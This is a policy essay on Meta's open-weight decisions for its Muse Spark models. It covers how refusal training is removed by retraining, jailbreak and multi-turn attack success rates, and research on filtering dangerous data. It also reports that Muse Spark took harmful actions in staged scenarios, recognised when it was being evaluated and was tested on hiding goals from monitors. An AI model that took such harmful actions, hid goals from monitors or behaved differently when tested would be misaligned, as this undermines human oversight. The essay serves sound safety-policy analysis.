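Refusal training does not stop a determined user of an open model, because people who have the weights can remove it. Most attackers would not need the skill to do this themselves, since one person can share an altered copy with everyone else.

In an August 2025 study of worst-case risks, OpenAI researchers played the part of a skilled, well-funded attacker. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with about 117 billion weights that the company was about to release. They trained it to be as capable as possible at tasks related to biological threats, with access to a web browser, and at cybersecurity, using capture-the-flag exercises.

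Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the level the company calls "High" in both fields. gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology compared with existing open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI said the results contributed to its decision to release the model.

In the study, OpenAI assumed that gpt-oss's safeguards would fail and found that the model was not capable enough for the failure to matter much, so the study does not show that the safeguards were durable. This is a sound way to decide on an open release, but it can justify releasing only models that are below the danger level without any safeguards. It also assumes that the developer's researchers are at least as good at drawing out dangerous abilities as anyone who later downloads the model. Training methods and tools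 keep improving after a release, so a worst case measured on release day may look too optimistic a few years later.

Removing dangerous knowledge is more promising, because an attacker then has to teach it to the model rather than unlock what is already there. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, after filtering out text on biological topics that could help someone make a weapon. Then they tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on such text. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after the main training run had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models.

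This is probably the best evidence that a safeguard in the weights can last, but the models were small. Muse Spark Open has nearly 120 times as many weights, and a model of that size may be able to infer things it was not taught. The attacks were fairly small too. At six operations per weight per token, training on 300 million tokens took about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly an eight-millionth of the 10²⁶ that bring a model under Meta's framework. Filtering that withstands an attack of this size might stop a lone amateur, but it would not necessarily stop a state, or a company that wanted to restore the knowledge for legitimate research and might then publish the result.

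O'Brien, Casper and colleagues also found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. This weakness matters more for recent models. According to *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a PyTorch post by Meta engineers, Meta trained Muse Spark Open to browse the web, and the model can take in a million tokens at once. Even with perfectly filtered training data, such a model could read much of the missing material before answering. The attacker would still have to find the right documents or get the model to find them, which is a real obstacle for a novice but a small one for an expert.

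Filtering also suits biology better than cybersecurity, because a programming assistant needs to recognise flaws in code but not to know how to grow a pathogen. Meta acknowledges in its framework that offensive and defensive behaviour are hard to separate cleanly. Removing enough knowledge to prevent attacks would probably make the model worse at ordinary programming.

In their 2026 survey of open-weight risk management, Casper and colleagues listed 16 open technical problems and described the field as nascent. The evidence so far supports using filtering as one layer of protection, but not relying on any safeguard in the weights to keep a dangerous model safe.

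### Whether a high rating amounts to a ban

If no safeguard in the weights is durable, a high risk rating should rule out open release. Meta considers how far its safeguards reduce the risk of a closed model, but there would be no lasting reduction for an open one, so its risk after mitigation would be the same as before.

The risk could be even higher, because outsiders can add abilities as well as remove refusals. In version 2, Meta says it will account for this by training the model further in the relevant field before releasing weights, to estimate the upper limit of its abilities. If no safeguard survives retraining, "deploy with mitigations" would in practice mean "do not release" for open weights, as in version 1.1.

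This limit would be much firmer than anything in Zuckerberg's letters and interviews. It would also take effect long before superintelligence, at the point where a model could help a small group with a known weapon. But it is an inference from the framework and current research, not a rule Meta has stated, and Meta could still publish a high-risk model in several ways.

Meta's most defensible option would be to train a separate version that never learned the dangerous material. If Meta's own testers then tried hard to restore the knowledge and failed, a lower risk rating would be fair. This would be expensive, because Meta would have to filter the data before the main training run, and it would in effect be releasing a different model.

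Meta could also point to obstacles outside the model. The framework lets it consider an attacker's costs and access to computing power, restricted materials and laboratories. These obstacles are real, and a model that runs only in a data centre is less useful to a small cell than one that runs on a laptop. But hardware gets cheaper, and anyone can rent it. In October, Meta advertised that two Apple desktop computers were enough to run Muse Spark Open, which makes it hard for the company to argue that the model's size keeps it away from criminals.

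A third argument would be that people can already download something equally dangerous. This argument is possible because Meta's uplift studies may include existing AI models in the baseline.

Meta might test the safeguards too narrowly. Its illustrative standard for refusals in biology refers only to a "typical adversarial attack portfolio". If that portfolio contained only cleverly worded requests, an open model could meet the standard and still lose its safeguards soon after release. Such a portfolio would violate Meta's rule that tests for open release must allow for retraining. Outsiders should be able to notice the omission, because Meta promises to list and justify the attacks in its preparedness reports.

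### How Meta rated Muse Spark in April

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April 2026, 20 days after the launch. It rates the closed model inside Meta AI.

| Risk area | Before mitigation | After mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | High | Moderate or lower |
| Cybersecurity | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
| Loss of control | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |

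Meta gave Muse Spark, its first closed flagship, the high rating as a precaution. It had not shown that the model could help someone build a weapon, but its test results were worrying enough that it could not rule this out. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in laboratory work with viruses, Muse Spark scored 49.7%, well above the experts' baseline. Llama 4 Maverick, the last flagship Meta released with open weights, came out a year earlier and scored 26.1%.

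Knowledge tests are weak evidence of whether someone could carry out an attack, so Meta also worked with the company Faculty on 44 tasks that normally hold attackers back. Some involve making or releasing a chemical or biological agent, and others are operational, involving planning and secrecy. Specialists wrote a scoring guide for each task. Meta called an answer "possibly enabling" if it earned at least half of the points and "likely enabling" if it earned at least 70%. Muse Spark earned at least half of the points on 10 of the 15 chemical tasks, about half of the 16 biological ones and 12 of the 13 operational ones.

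Meta ran these tests on a version of Muse Spark without the usual safety training, to measure what the model could do when it didn't refuse. Even that version sometimes refused, as did the open-weight models that Meta tested for comparison. Meta used the same jailbreak, a way of getting round refusals, on all of them and reduced refusals to a manageable level without any apparent loss of quality. This required no retraining, so refusals can be weak even before anyone alters the weights.

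The results are uncertain in both directions. The models had no tools or internet access, so Meta regards the scores as a lower bound. Experts disagreed about what level of performance would make a difference in the real world. One of the AI models that Meta was comparing with Muse Spark also marked the answers.

That model, which Meta identifies only as a leading open-weight model, did nearly as well as Muse Spark. It reached the lower mark on 8 chemical, 9 biological and 12 operational tasks. Meta rated Muse Spark high even though anyone could already download this similar model, so it evidently did not treat the model's availability as a reason for a lower rating. This helps clarify how Meta applies version 2, whose wording doesn't settle the point. If Meta later used the same comparison to rate an open model moderate, it would be holding that model to a looser standard than its closed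 one.

### How much of Muse Spark's protection was in the weights

Meta lowered the chemical and biological risk to moderate with refusals, measures to deter persistent misuse and analysis of users' activity over time. It did not describe all of these safeguards because it thought doing so would weaken them. The deterrence and the long-term analysis require Meta to see what users are doing, so neither would apply to a copy of the model that someone downloads and runs themselves.

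Meta's best published evidence concerns refusals. BioTIER contains 501 requests on sensitive biological topics, and Meta AI refused 98.0% of them. Under five kinds of standard attack, it still refused more than 92%. These rates are far above the 80% and 40% in the framework's example. Two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-R1, refused only 21.2% and 13.3% of the requests when no attack was used. Attackers therefore don't have to wait for Meta to release a model that will answer such requests, though these two may contain less knowledge than Meta's.

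But Meta measured these refusal rates on the complete product, including its instructions to the model and its defences against misuse, so they don't show how often the weights alone would have refused. In cybersecurity, where Meta published results for both, attacks succeeded about as often against the bare model (9.0%) as against the product, Meta AI (8.2%). In another test, the bare model wrongly refused 11.0% of harmless cybersecurity questions, compared with 30.3% for Meta AI's instant mode and 17.6% for its thinking mode. Some of the product's caution clearly came from outside the weights.

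The bare model was also fairly vulnerable to persistent attacks. On a broad test of disallowed requests, an AI attacker that adapted its approach over several turns succeeded against it 44.6% of the time, compared with 31.7% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Such attacks are riskier for the attacker on a monitored service, because each failed attempt gives the operator another chance to notice.

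Meta did not test what would happen if someone retrained Muse Spark for harmful purposes. It disclosed this and explained that it had assumed "a user without access to model weights". That assumption was reasonable for a closed product, but it means the April report cannot support an open release of the same model, however good the refusal rates are.

Other parts of the assessment depended on the model staying closed. Meta concentrated on known weapons and postponed a full assessment of whether the model could help with biological weapons that have new capabilities. It thought Muse Spark might pose similar risks in that area, but said that future deployments would trigger the full assessment. Anyone who has the weights can also connect the model directly to biological design software. Meta thought the model's skill with such software matters most when users can make that kind of direct connection,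 for example through an API.

Muse Spark received a low rating for loss of control partly because it could not defeat automated monitoring. In tests, it struggled to pursue a hidden goal alongside its main task without doing noticeably worse. This is reassuring when somebody is monitoring the model, but a downloaded copy may have no monitor, so other results matter more there. In staged situations designed to provoke misconduct by AI agents, Muse Spark took harmful actions 47.7% of the time, just under the 50% that Meta's framework gives as an example of an acceptable limit. Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 took none.

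Good behaviour in tests may not reliably predict good behaviour elsewhere. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, told Meta that Muse Spark showed the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed, meaning that the model often recognised it was being tested. Meta found that this affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or launch decisions. Meta also acknowledged that a sufficiently strategic model could make its answers look credible, and that behavioural tests alone could not rule this out.

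### What changed for Muse Spark Open

According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (9 July 2026), version 1.1 also reached the high-risk threshold before mitigation, though not for loss of control. Meta again used several layers of safeguards to reduce the risk to moderate or lower. It released version 1.2 in August and, after further safety training, released the weights as Muse Spark Open on 15 October.

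PyTorch says that training was meant to make the model more robust against misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails". This addresses one problem with relying on the April figures. The bare model now has to refuse requests that Meta's servers might previously have caught. If the training worked, it should help the many people who run the model without adding their own filters, and it should stop some casual misuse.

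A model that resists harmful requests may still lose its safeguards when it is retrained. The PyTorch post also says that TorchTitan, a free system for training models, supports further training of Muse Spark Open from the day of release, including reinforcement learning. Providing that support is not improper, and people would find other tools if Meta provided none. But it makes retraining an ordinary use of the product, so Meta had good reason to test how retraining affects the safeguards.

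Meta did not mention such a test in its release announcement. It may well have allowed for retraining, as the April version of the framework requires, but readers can only infer this from the statement that the evaluation was "in line with" the framework.

The announcement also doesn't explain how a successor to two high-risk models became safe enough to publish. Meta might have found that Muse Spark Open was only moderate-risk before mitigation. That would need some explanation, because the model is newer than the two Meta rated high-risk, though a model designed mainly for programming isn't necessarily better at biology. Meta could also have lowered the risk by carefully filtering the training data. But PyTorch says the open model has the same base model as Muse Spark 1.3, so Meta doesn't seem to have trained a separate base without the dangerous knowledge just for open release.

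Alternatively, Meta might have rated the model high and concluded that the additional training would withstand retraining. That would be an important technical result, since safety training added at that stage has generally not lasted, and outside researchers could check the claim on the public weights. Meta might also have relied on the similar open models already in circulation, but that would be hard to reconcile with its rating of Muse Spark in April. Or it might have relied on tests that left the weights unchanged, which would be hard to reconcile with its rule on open weights.

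Meta had not yet published its full evaluation report when it released the weights. To justify the release, the report would have to include the model's rating before mitigation, its dangerous abilities after further training by Meta's testers, and its refusal rates after the testers tried to remove the safeguards. Meta would also have to disclose whether it completed the assessment of new biological weapons that it postponed in April. It could publish all of this as ratings and scores, without revealing the dangerous questions or how the testers altered the model. OpenAI published a comparable analysis of gpt-oss in August 2025, when it released the weights.

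## What Meta released, what it kept, and why

Muse Spark Open was Meta's first large open-weight language model in eighteen months. Since Llama 4, the company had launched four closed versions of Muse Spark and published the weights of one small model, Muse Glimmer. Three days before releasing Muse Spark Open, Meta launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, without publishing its weights.

### From Llama 4 to Muse Ember

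The table covers Meta's main language models since April 2025. The numerical scores are from the Intelligence Index, in which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis combines the results of many tests into one number.

| Launch | Model | Capability | Access and licence | Reason or aim Meta gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Behind main rivals | Open weights, Llama licence | Zuckerberg's 2024 case for openness |
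| Previewed April 2025 | Llama 4 Behemoth | Larger than Scout and Maverick | Never released | Still in training when announced |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Strong on health and images, weaker at coding | Closed: Meta's apps, private API preview | None for closing the weights |
| 9 July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Behind rivals' flagships on a coding test | Closed: paid API | Strong models at "very low cost" |
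| 5 August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | About one index point above Muse Spark Open | Closed at launch: paid API | Open version promised within days |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | 30 billion weights | Open weights, Apache 2.0 | Individual empowerment, balance of power |
| 2 September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Ahead of all Chinese models, by Meta's account | Closed: paid API | Undecided about the weights |
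| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Close to the best rival models | Closed: paid API and coding tool | "Security and performance", as reported |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Above 38 | Open weights, Muse Model License | Access to the best models for everyone |
| 9 November 2026 | Muse Ember | 36 | Paid API | Cheap, repetitive work by AI agents |

Behemoth had nearly two trillion weights, and Meta used it to teach the two smaller Llama 4 models. In July 2025 the New York Times reported that Meta had delayed Behemoth because it performed poorly in internal tests. According to the newspaper, senior members of the new superintelligence laboratory, including Wang, had discussed abandoning it and building a closed model instead. Meta replied that its position on open source had not changed. This discussion came before Zuckerberg's letter about the novel safety concerns of superintelligence.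 Meta's leaders were therefore already considering a closed flagship when the problem with their best candidate for open release was poor performance rather than danger.

Nine months later, Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes the model's abilities and safety tests at length but gives no reason for withholding the weights. Only selected partners could use the API, which, as Fortune pointed out, made Muse Spark even more proprietary than its rivals' paid models. *Life After Llama* reported that the model led on some health and multimodal tests but fell short in coding and in agentic work, where a model carries out a task over many steps. Meta kept the weights closed even though the model was very far from surpassing people in every way.

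Meta began selling access widely in July with Muse Spark 1.1, the first model on its new Model API, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. Muse Spark 1.2 followed on 5 August. Five days later, Meta released Muse Glimmer, which runs on a single consumer graphics card (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). Muse Glimmer has an Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that lets people use, change and sell the model with very few conditions.

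When Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it had not decided whether to publish the model's weights but still planned to publish those of 1.2 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). It later launched Muse Wonder and a second version, Muse Wonder Full. *Muse Wonder* (Meta, 2026) describes them as the company's most capable models and "a major leap toward personal superintelligence". Customers can use Muse Wonder through the API or Meta's programming tool, Muse Code, but only Muse Code subscribers got Muse Wonder Full at launch.

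Wang gave the clearest account of Meta's practice that October. Citing Bloomberg, Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta generally does not open-source its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, but wants to keep offering high-quality open alternatives. This is a second-hand paraphrase, so we can't infer much from the two reasons. "Security" might mean preventing misuse or protecting trade secrets, and "performance" might mean how well the model runs on Meta's servers or Meta's lead over competitors.

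From Llama 2 to Llama 4, Meta published the best models it launched. Now it sells its best model and publishes a weaker one. Whether Meta withholds a model therefore depends on how the model ranks among Meta's own. A model can become eligible for release because Meta has built a better one, even though the older model is as dangerous as before.

### A delay of ten weeks

Meta began selling Muse Spark 1.2 on 5 August and gave away a version of it, Muse Spark Open, 71 days later, on 15 October. This is a single case, and Meta may not repeat it. Counting from the first Muse Spark in April, the gap was 190 days, but that model was weaker.

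Meta planned the open release almost from the start. Lambert (2026) recalled in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that by 10 August, Wang was saying Meta was preparing to publish the weights of 1.2. That left 66 days for safety training, testing and anything else Meta wanted to finish first. The dates don't show how much of that time the safety work needed, but by the end of it Meta had launched two stronger models, the second only three days before it released the weights.

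A delay can help defenders prepare, but Meta did not design this one for that purpose. It sold access to 1.2 to the public, including any attackers who could avoid its monitoring, rather than reserving the model for people fixing software or building other defences. Ten weeks would have been short even if selected defenders had had exclusive access. In Commey's model of release decisions, with his illustrative rates, a 71-day head start gives a defender about a 35% chance of having protection in place before attackers have a substitute or the weights become public, compared with about 70% for a full year.

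Meta took longer to release Muse Glimmer, a smaller model distilled from the Muse Spark series, publishing it 124 days after Spark's launch. But Glimmer was a new product, so the interval reflects when Meta built it more than how long Meta held anything back.

### The gap between Meta's best open and closed models

Muse Spark Open came out after 1.3 but scored lower. Lambert thought it much more likely that Meta had started from 1.2 than that safety training had damaged the model, as some observers suspected. If Meta did start from 1.2, safety training lowered the model's score by only about one point on the Artificial Analysis index. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) also identifies 1.2 as the starting point. So Meta didn't weaken the model much before releasing it, and nearly all of the gap between its best open and best closed models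 comes from what it built after 1.2.

The models fall roughly in this order of general capability, from weakest to strongest:

| Model | Weights | Evidence for its place |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Ember | Closed at launch | 36 on the index |
| Mistral Large 4 (French) | Announced as open | 38 on the index |
| Muse Spark Open | Open | Above Mistral Large 4, near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Open only in the version above | About one index point above Muse Spark Open |
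| GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 (Chinese) | Open | Above Muse Spark Open, according to Lambert |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed | Ahead of any Chinese model at launch, according to Wang |
| Muse Wonder | Closed | Behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks, according to Lambert |

The ranking of 1.3 is the least certain because it depends on Wang's own comparison, but the other rankings are enough to show how far Meta's open model trails its closed one. Lambert considered Muse Wonder, the closed model, similar to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which puts it among the strongest in the world. Several Chinese models that anyone can download rank between it and Meta's open model.

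The gap between Muse Spark Open and Muse Spark 1.3 has two parts, and outsiders could close one more fully than the other. The two models share a base model, which is the result of the long first stage of training on text and other data. With 1.3, Meta therefore mostly withheld the later training that turns a base model into a useful assistant or agent. Other developers know how to do that kind of training and can apply their own version to the published weights.

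Muse Wonder has a larger and stronger base, which outsiders can't reproduce without a huge amount of computing power. Meta trained it at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt. Meta also published some evidence that the base matters, from a comparison of Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full on tasks like those it had trained them for and on tasks it had not targeted. Given its scores on the familiar tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar ones than the trend for Muse Spark 1.3 would predict. Someone who keeps training Muse Spark Open might therefore match Muse Wonder at a few chosen tasks and still fall short on others.

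### Behind the leading Chinese open models

When Meta released Muse Spark Open, Kimi K3 had been out for 91 days and GLM 5.3 for 58. Both are still ahead of it in general capability. Riley reported that Kimi K3 scored 85 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a programming test in which a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer, while Muse Spark Open scored 76.4. GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8, another Chinese model, also did better than Muse Spark Open.

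Muse Spark Open was stronger at using tools. It scored 89.2 on MCP-Atlas, which tests whether a model can work out from a plain-language instruction which of 220 tools to call and in what order. That was higher than every rival in Meta's comparison, including the Chinese models. On JobBench, a test for agents, it scored 61.8, about twice as high as the American open models Inkling (31.1) and Nemotron 3 Ultra (27.2). Meta chose which tests to publish, so the comparison may favor its model, though it included a test that its model lost.

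Meta's release therefore improved the position of American open models much more than it added to what people could download. Lambert wrote that without Meta's model and Beam, a model from the American company Reflection, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. He estimated that the gap between the best American and Chinese open models had shrunk by roughly half.

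This matters commercially because customers do not choose by test scores alone. Lambert has found that Western open models get far more adoption than Chinese models of similar size and performance, even though the Chinese ones are usually released first. An American bank that doesn't want to rely on Chinese software may still prefer a Western model that is second-rate by world standards. According to Kitson, Wang told Bloomberg that he expected open-source AI to dominate the sector and wanted it to stay centred in the United States.

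### A licence that charges large hosts

Meta gave Muse Spark Open a more restrictive licence than Muse Glimmer. In its announcement, Meta mentioned only "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. Riley reported that developers pay nothing to adapt the model or ship it inside their own software, but that products built on it must display a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label. Riley also reported that Meta forbids using the model in the military and in critical infrastructure.

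The main commercial condition applies to high-revenue companies, but published accounts of it conflict. According to Riley, a company that charges customers for running the model on its servers needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue exceeds $20 million in 12 months. Lambert puts the threshold at more than $20 million *per month* across the company's entire business, which is twelve times as high. The largest cloud companies would need an agreement under either account, but a host that takes in $5 million a month would need one only under Riley's.

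Both accounts describe a Muse clause that, unlike the one in the Llama licences, affects companies whose business is running other people's models for a fee. Llama 2's licence required special permission for services with more than 700 million monthly users, which affected a few very large companies but not specialised hosting companies. Lambert says other prominent developers of open models have adopted thresholds similar to Muse's so that they can negotiate a share of hosts' revenue.

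Meta and the hosts do not seem to have competed on price, at least at first. *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed five outside hosts the day after the release, all charging $1.25 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words) and $4.25 per million output tokens. Meta had charged the same for the closed version of 1.2. The hosts may have agreed to share revenue with Meta, or they may just have copied its price on the first day.

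Lambert also reads the licence as applying to the model's outputs and to models derived from it, which leaves some doubt about whether developers can safely use the model to generate training data. If he is right, the licence is in tension with Zuckerberg's argument two months earlier, in defence of distillation, that people may learn from anything they can observe. Lambert expects many users to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only egregious violations.

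### Three explanations and what each predicts

Meta may have closed its best models because they were dangerous, because it could make more money from them that way, or because it was rebuilding after Llama 4 and was not ready to publish. More than one of these reasons could apply, but each would lead Meta to behave somewhat differently.

| | Safety | Commerce | Catching up after Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
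| When Meta closes a model | When it reaches a dangerous ability | When it becomes a product or gives Meta a lead | While Meta is rebuilding and unsure of its models |
| When Meta opens a model | When tests show the risk is acceptable with the weights public | When Meta sells something better | When the new organisation is working well |
| Size of open models | Any size, if not dangerous | Any size, if it doesn't hurt Meta's own products | Any size that wins back developers |
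| Licence | Bans on dangerous uses | Payment from companies that resell the model | Few conditions, to encourage adoption |
| Published reasons | A risk rating and a particular harm | Competition, performance or nothing | Readiness |

Several of the main facts fit all three explanations, so they don't prove Meta's motives, good or bad. When Meta kept the first Muse Spark closed, it had rated the model high-risk in chemistry and biology before mitigation, wanted it for its own apps, and was nine months into an overhaul. Meta could have spent the ten-week delay on safety training, on launching better products or on preparing a large release properly. Any of the three motives could also lead a company to open a small model like Glimmer first.

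### What catching up can explain

The rebuilding of Meta's AI division explains the long pause well. Meta needed time to build a good new model, and Zuckerberg said in August 2026 that Meta would resume open releases because Meta Superintelligence Labs was up and running. Meta had also just been accused of cheating on tests, so it may also have wanted to launch its next model under its own control and fix embarrassing faults before anyone could download it.

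But being behind had been a reason for Meta to open its models in 2023 and 2024, when free weights made its rivals' main product cheaper. In April 2026 Meta was behind again and kept its weights closed. So "catching up" has to mean that Meta lacked something it needed for an open release, such as confidence in the model or staff to prepare it, and not just that it was behind.

That shortage should have ended by October. Meta described Muse Wonder's results as state of the art, and Lambert, an outside observer, was nearly as favourable. If rebuilding had been the main obstacle, Meta should have opened this model, but it kept it closed. The licence also suggests that rebuilding was not the main obstacle. Lambert considers a complicated custom licence an unnecessary risk for laboratories trying to regain adoption, and Meta had just shown with Glimmer that it could use a simple one.

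Rebuilding therefore explains why Meta published no large language model for eighteen months, but not why it kept its best model closed after the rebuilding succeeded.

### What commerce can explain

The simplest commercial explanation is that Meta wanted to sell access, which it couldn't do if it gave the weights away. This doesn't fit April very well, because Meta didn't open its API to the general public until July. The API also doesn't look like a plan to earn a lot of money quickly. Zuckerberg said in July that Meta was aiming for strong models at very low cost, as Fortune reported. Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks model prices, listed 1.2 at $4.25 per million output tokens. According to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, Anthropic and OpenAI charged between $25 and $50 for their stronger models that summer.

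At a price of $4.25 per million output tokens, Meta would have to sell about 235 trillion output tokens to take in $1 billion, which is less than 2% of the $66–72 billion it had expected to invest in 2025. API income may grow, but it can hardly have been the main reason to keep Muse Spark's weights closed.

There are better commercial reasons. In April 2024 Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta might keep a model closed if it became "more of the product itself", and Muse Spark did. It went into the Meta AI assistant first, and Meta planned to bring it to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and its smart glasses within weeks. Ars Technica reported that it would also use what people post on Meta's social networks. A competitor could not copy those networks, but if Meta had released the weights, it could have offered the same model in its own assistant.

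A closed model also brings in data. Willison found that Meta offered 1.2 at a second, much lower price, $0.10 for input and $0.20 for output, to customers who let it use their data to improve its products. Take a customer who sends 800 million tokens a month and gets 200 million back. At the standard price the bill is

*800 × $1.25 + 200 × $4.25 = $1,850*

and at the lower price it is

*800 × $0.10 + 200 × $0.20 = $120.*

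Meta gives up 94% of the revenue in exchange for the data, which strongly suggests that it values the data highly. People who run Muse Spark Open on their own machines don't send Meta any data.

The low prices may also have removed one of Meta's old reasons for openness. In 2024, publishing Llama was a way to make rivals' products cheaper. According to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, Zuckerberg presented the new API prices as an attack on competitors' economics. Meta can now put pressure on rivals' prices while keeping the weights, the customers and the data.

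If commerce was the main reason Meta closed models, it should also explain why Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open. By October, Meta gave up very little commercially by releasing them. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reported that Meta had priced 1.3 the same as its predecessor. If that price still held in October, customers could pay an outside host for Muse Spark Open or pay Meta the same amount for a better model. Competitors also gained little, since stronger Chinese models had been available for months. According to Kitson, Wang even welcomed the prospect of Chinese developers using Muse Spark Open, though he would presumably have felt differently about Muse Wonder.

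In return, Meta could expect payments from large hosts, free improvements to software that runs its models, and a reputation as the leading American developer of open models. The revenue clause fits this explanation closely. Meta applied it to the large model but not the small one, which earns hosts much less because people can run it on their own computers.

### Muse Ember

Muse Ember may be Meta's most informative release, although it is the least impressive. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) presented it on 9 November as a model for jobs that AI agents repeat all day, such as extracting data from documents or doing a small part of a programming task. It scores 36 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, at about a third of the cost per task. Meta sells access to it through its API for $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50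 per million output tokens.

Muse Spark Open must score above 38, because Lambert describes it as smarter than Mistral Large 4, which scored 38. Muse Ember, which Meta launched as a paid service, is therefore weaker overall than a model Meta had already given away, so general capability can't be the reason Meta withheld Ember's weights. Size can't be the reason either, though Zuckerberg said in July 2025 that Meta withheld some models because they were too big for most people to run. If "smallest" is literally true, Ember is smaller than Glimmer and would run on an ordinary computer.

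For now, commerce explains Meta's decision to withhold Muse Ember's weights better than safety does. Companies buy small, cheap models in bulk for their agents, and if the weights were public, any hosting company could compete with Meta for that business. Safety could still be the reason if Muse Ember were unusually good at something dangerous, but none of its advertised uses suggest that. Preparing a model for open release also takes work, so Meta may publish the weights later, as it did with 1.2.

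### What safety can explain

Meta had a good safety reason to keep the first Muse Spark closed, whether or not that was why it did so. Some of the safeguards that made this high-risk model acceptable worked only on Meta's own servers. Someone at Meta may well have made this argument in April.

Meta did not publicly make a safety case for keeping the model closed. A company that closes a model for safety has an obvious reason to say so, particularly when critics are accusing it of abandoning openness. Meta gave no reason at launch, and its later safety report did not compare open and closed release and conclude that open release was too dangerous. The simplest reading is that Meta had already chosen a closed launch for other reasons, so its safety staff never had to decide whether an open one was safe.

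The release of 1.2 is harder to reconcile with safety as the main reason. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* called that model a significant upgrade, and Meta had rated it high-risk before mitigation too. Yet Wang announced the plan to open its successor within five days of launch, before Meta had finished the additional safety training. He may have meant that Meta would publish the weights only if the model passed its tests. But if danger had kept the earlier models closed, one would expect Meta to explain what had changed, and it published the weights before the full evaluation report that might have explained it.

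Safety explains some of what Meta did. The extra training took time and money and made the model slightly worse on general tests, so Meta would have had little commercial reason to do it unless it cared about misuse, or at least about being blamed for it. The ban on military and critical-infrastructure uses may reflect similar concerns.

Wang's mention of "security" is also somewhat credible. Muse Wonder is much stronger than any open model Meta has released, and a careful developer could reasonably hesitate to release its weights. But his statement is weak evidence about Meta's motives, partly because he described a general practice for Meta's most advanced technology rather than a finding about Muse Wonder. It also sits uneasily with Zuckerberg's suggestion on the Sources podcast around the same time, reported by Kitson, that it could be dangerous if competitors kept their most powerful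 models secret. The two positions are less contradictory than they sound, because Meta sells access to Muse Wonder and so isn't keeping it secret. But OpenAI and Anthropic also sell access to their models through APIs, so this doesn't distinguish Meta from them.

Outsiders can learn whether Meta would give something up for safety only if it withholds a model that it has good commercial reasons to publish. That hasn't happened so far. Behemoth was disappointing, and Meta had commercial reasons to keep each of the closed Muse models. Its record is consistent both with a company that closes models for profit and with one that would close them for safety but hasn't yet had to choose between the two.

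Muse Wonder could eventually provide a better test. If Meta followed the timetable of 1.2, an open version would appear around 22 December 2026, though Wang has described Muse Wonder's class as one that Meta generally keeps closed. Meta's decision will be more revealing once it sells a clearly better model at a similar price, because its commercial reasons for keeping Muse Wonder closed would then be weak, as they were for 1.2 in October. If Meta still withheld the weights and published a risk rating to explain why, that would be the first good evidence that danger, and not just rank, determines which models it keeps closed.

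## What would hold Meta to its policy

People can rely on a promise without knowing the motives behind it if breaking it would do enough harm to whoever made it. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated this in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and would like to free his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim promises not to. The kidnapper can't rely on this promise, even if the victim means it, because once free the victim will have no reason to keep it. Schelling's solution is for the victim to confess to something he could be blackmailed for. The kidnapper can then let him go, because he could reveal the secret if the victim went to the police.

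Schelling made the same point about companies. Textbooks list being sued among a corporation's legal rights. This right helps a company borrow, because hardly anyone would lend money to a company they could not take to court.

His reasoning suggests four tests for a company's promise about its AI models:

1. Did the company fix in advance what would trigger the promise?
2. Can outsiders see that the trigger has been met?
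3. Does breaking the promise cost the company anything?
4. Does keeping the promise serve the company anyway?

The first two tests determine whether anyone could recognise a breach. The other two concern the company's motive to comply, and passing one of them may be enough. This is because a company that profits from keeping its word doesn't need the threat of punishment, at least until its circumstances change.

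### Two promises, four tests

Meta's promise to keep releasing open models and its promise to withhold dangerous ones do quite differently on these tests.

| Test | Keep releasing open models | Withhold dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger fixed in advance | No: "some" models, with no size, rank or schedule | Partly: risk ratings, with the clearest figures for cybersecurity |
| Visible to outsiders | Yes, but it is unclear what would count as a breach | Mainly through Meta's own reports |
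| Costly to break | Lost goodwill among developers | Small fines in California, possibly large ones in the EU |
| Serves Meta anyway | When Meta sells something better | When publishing would cost Meta sales or a lead |

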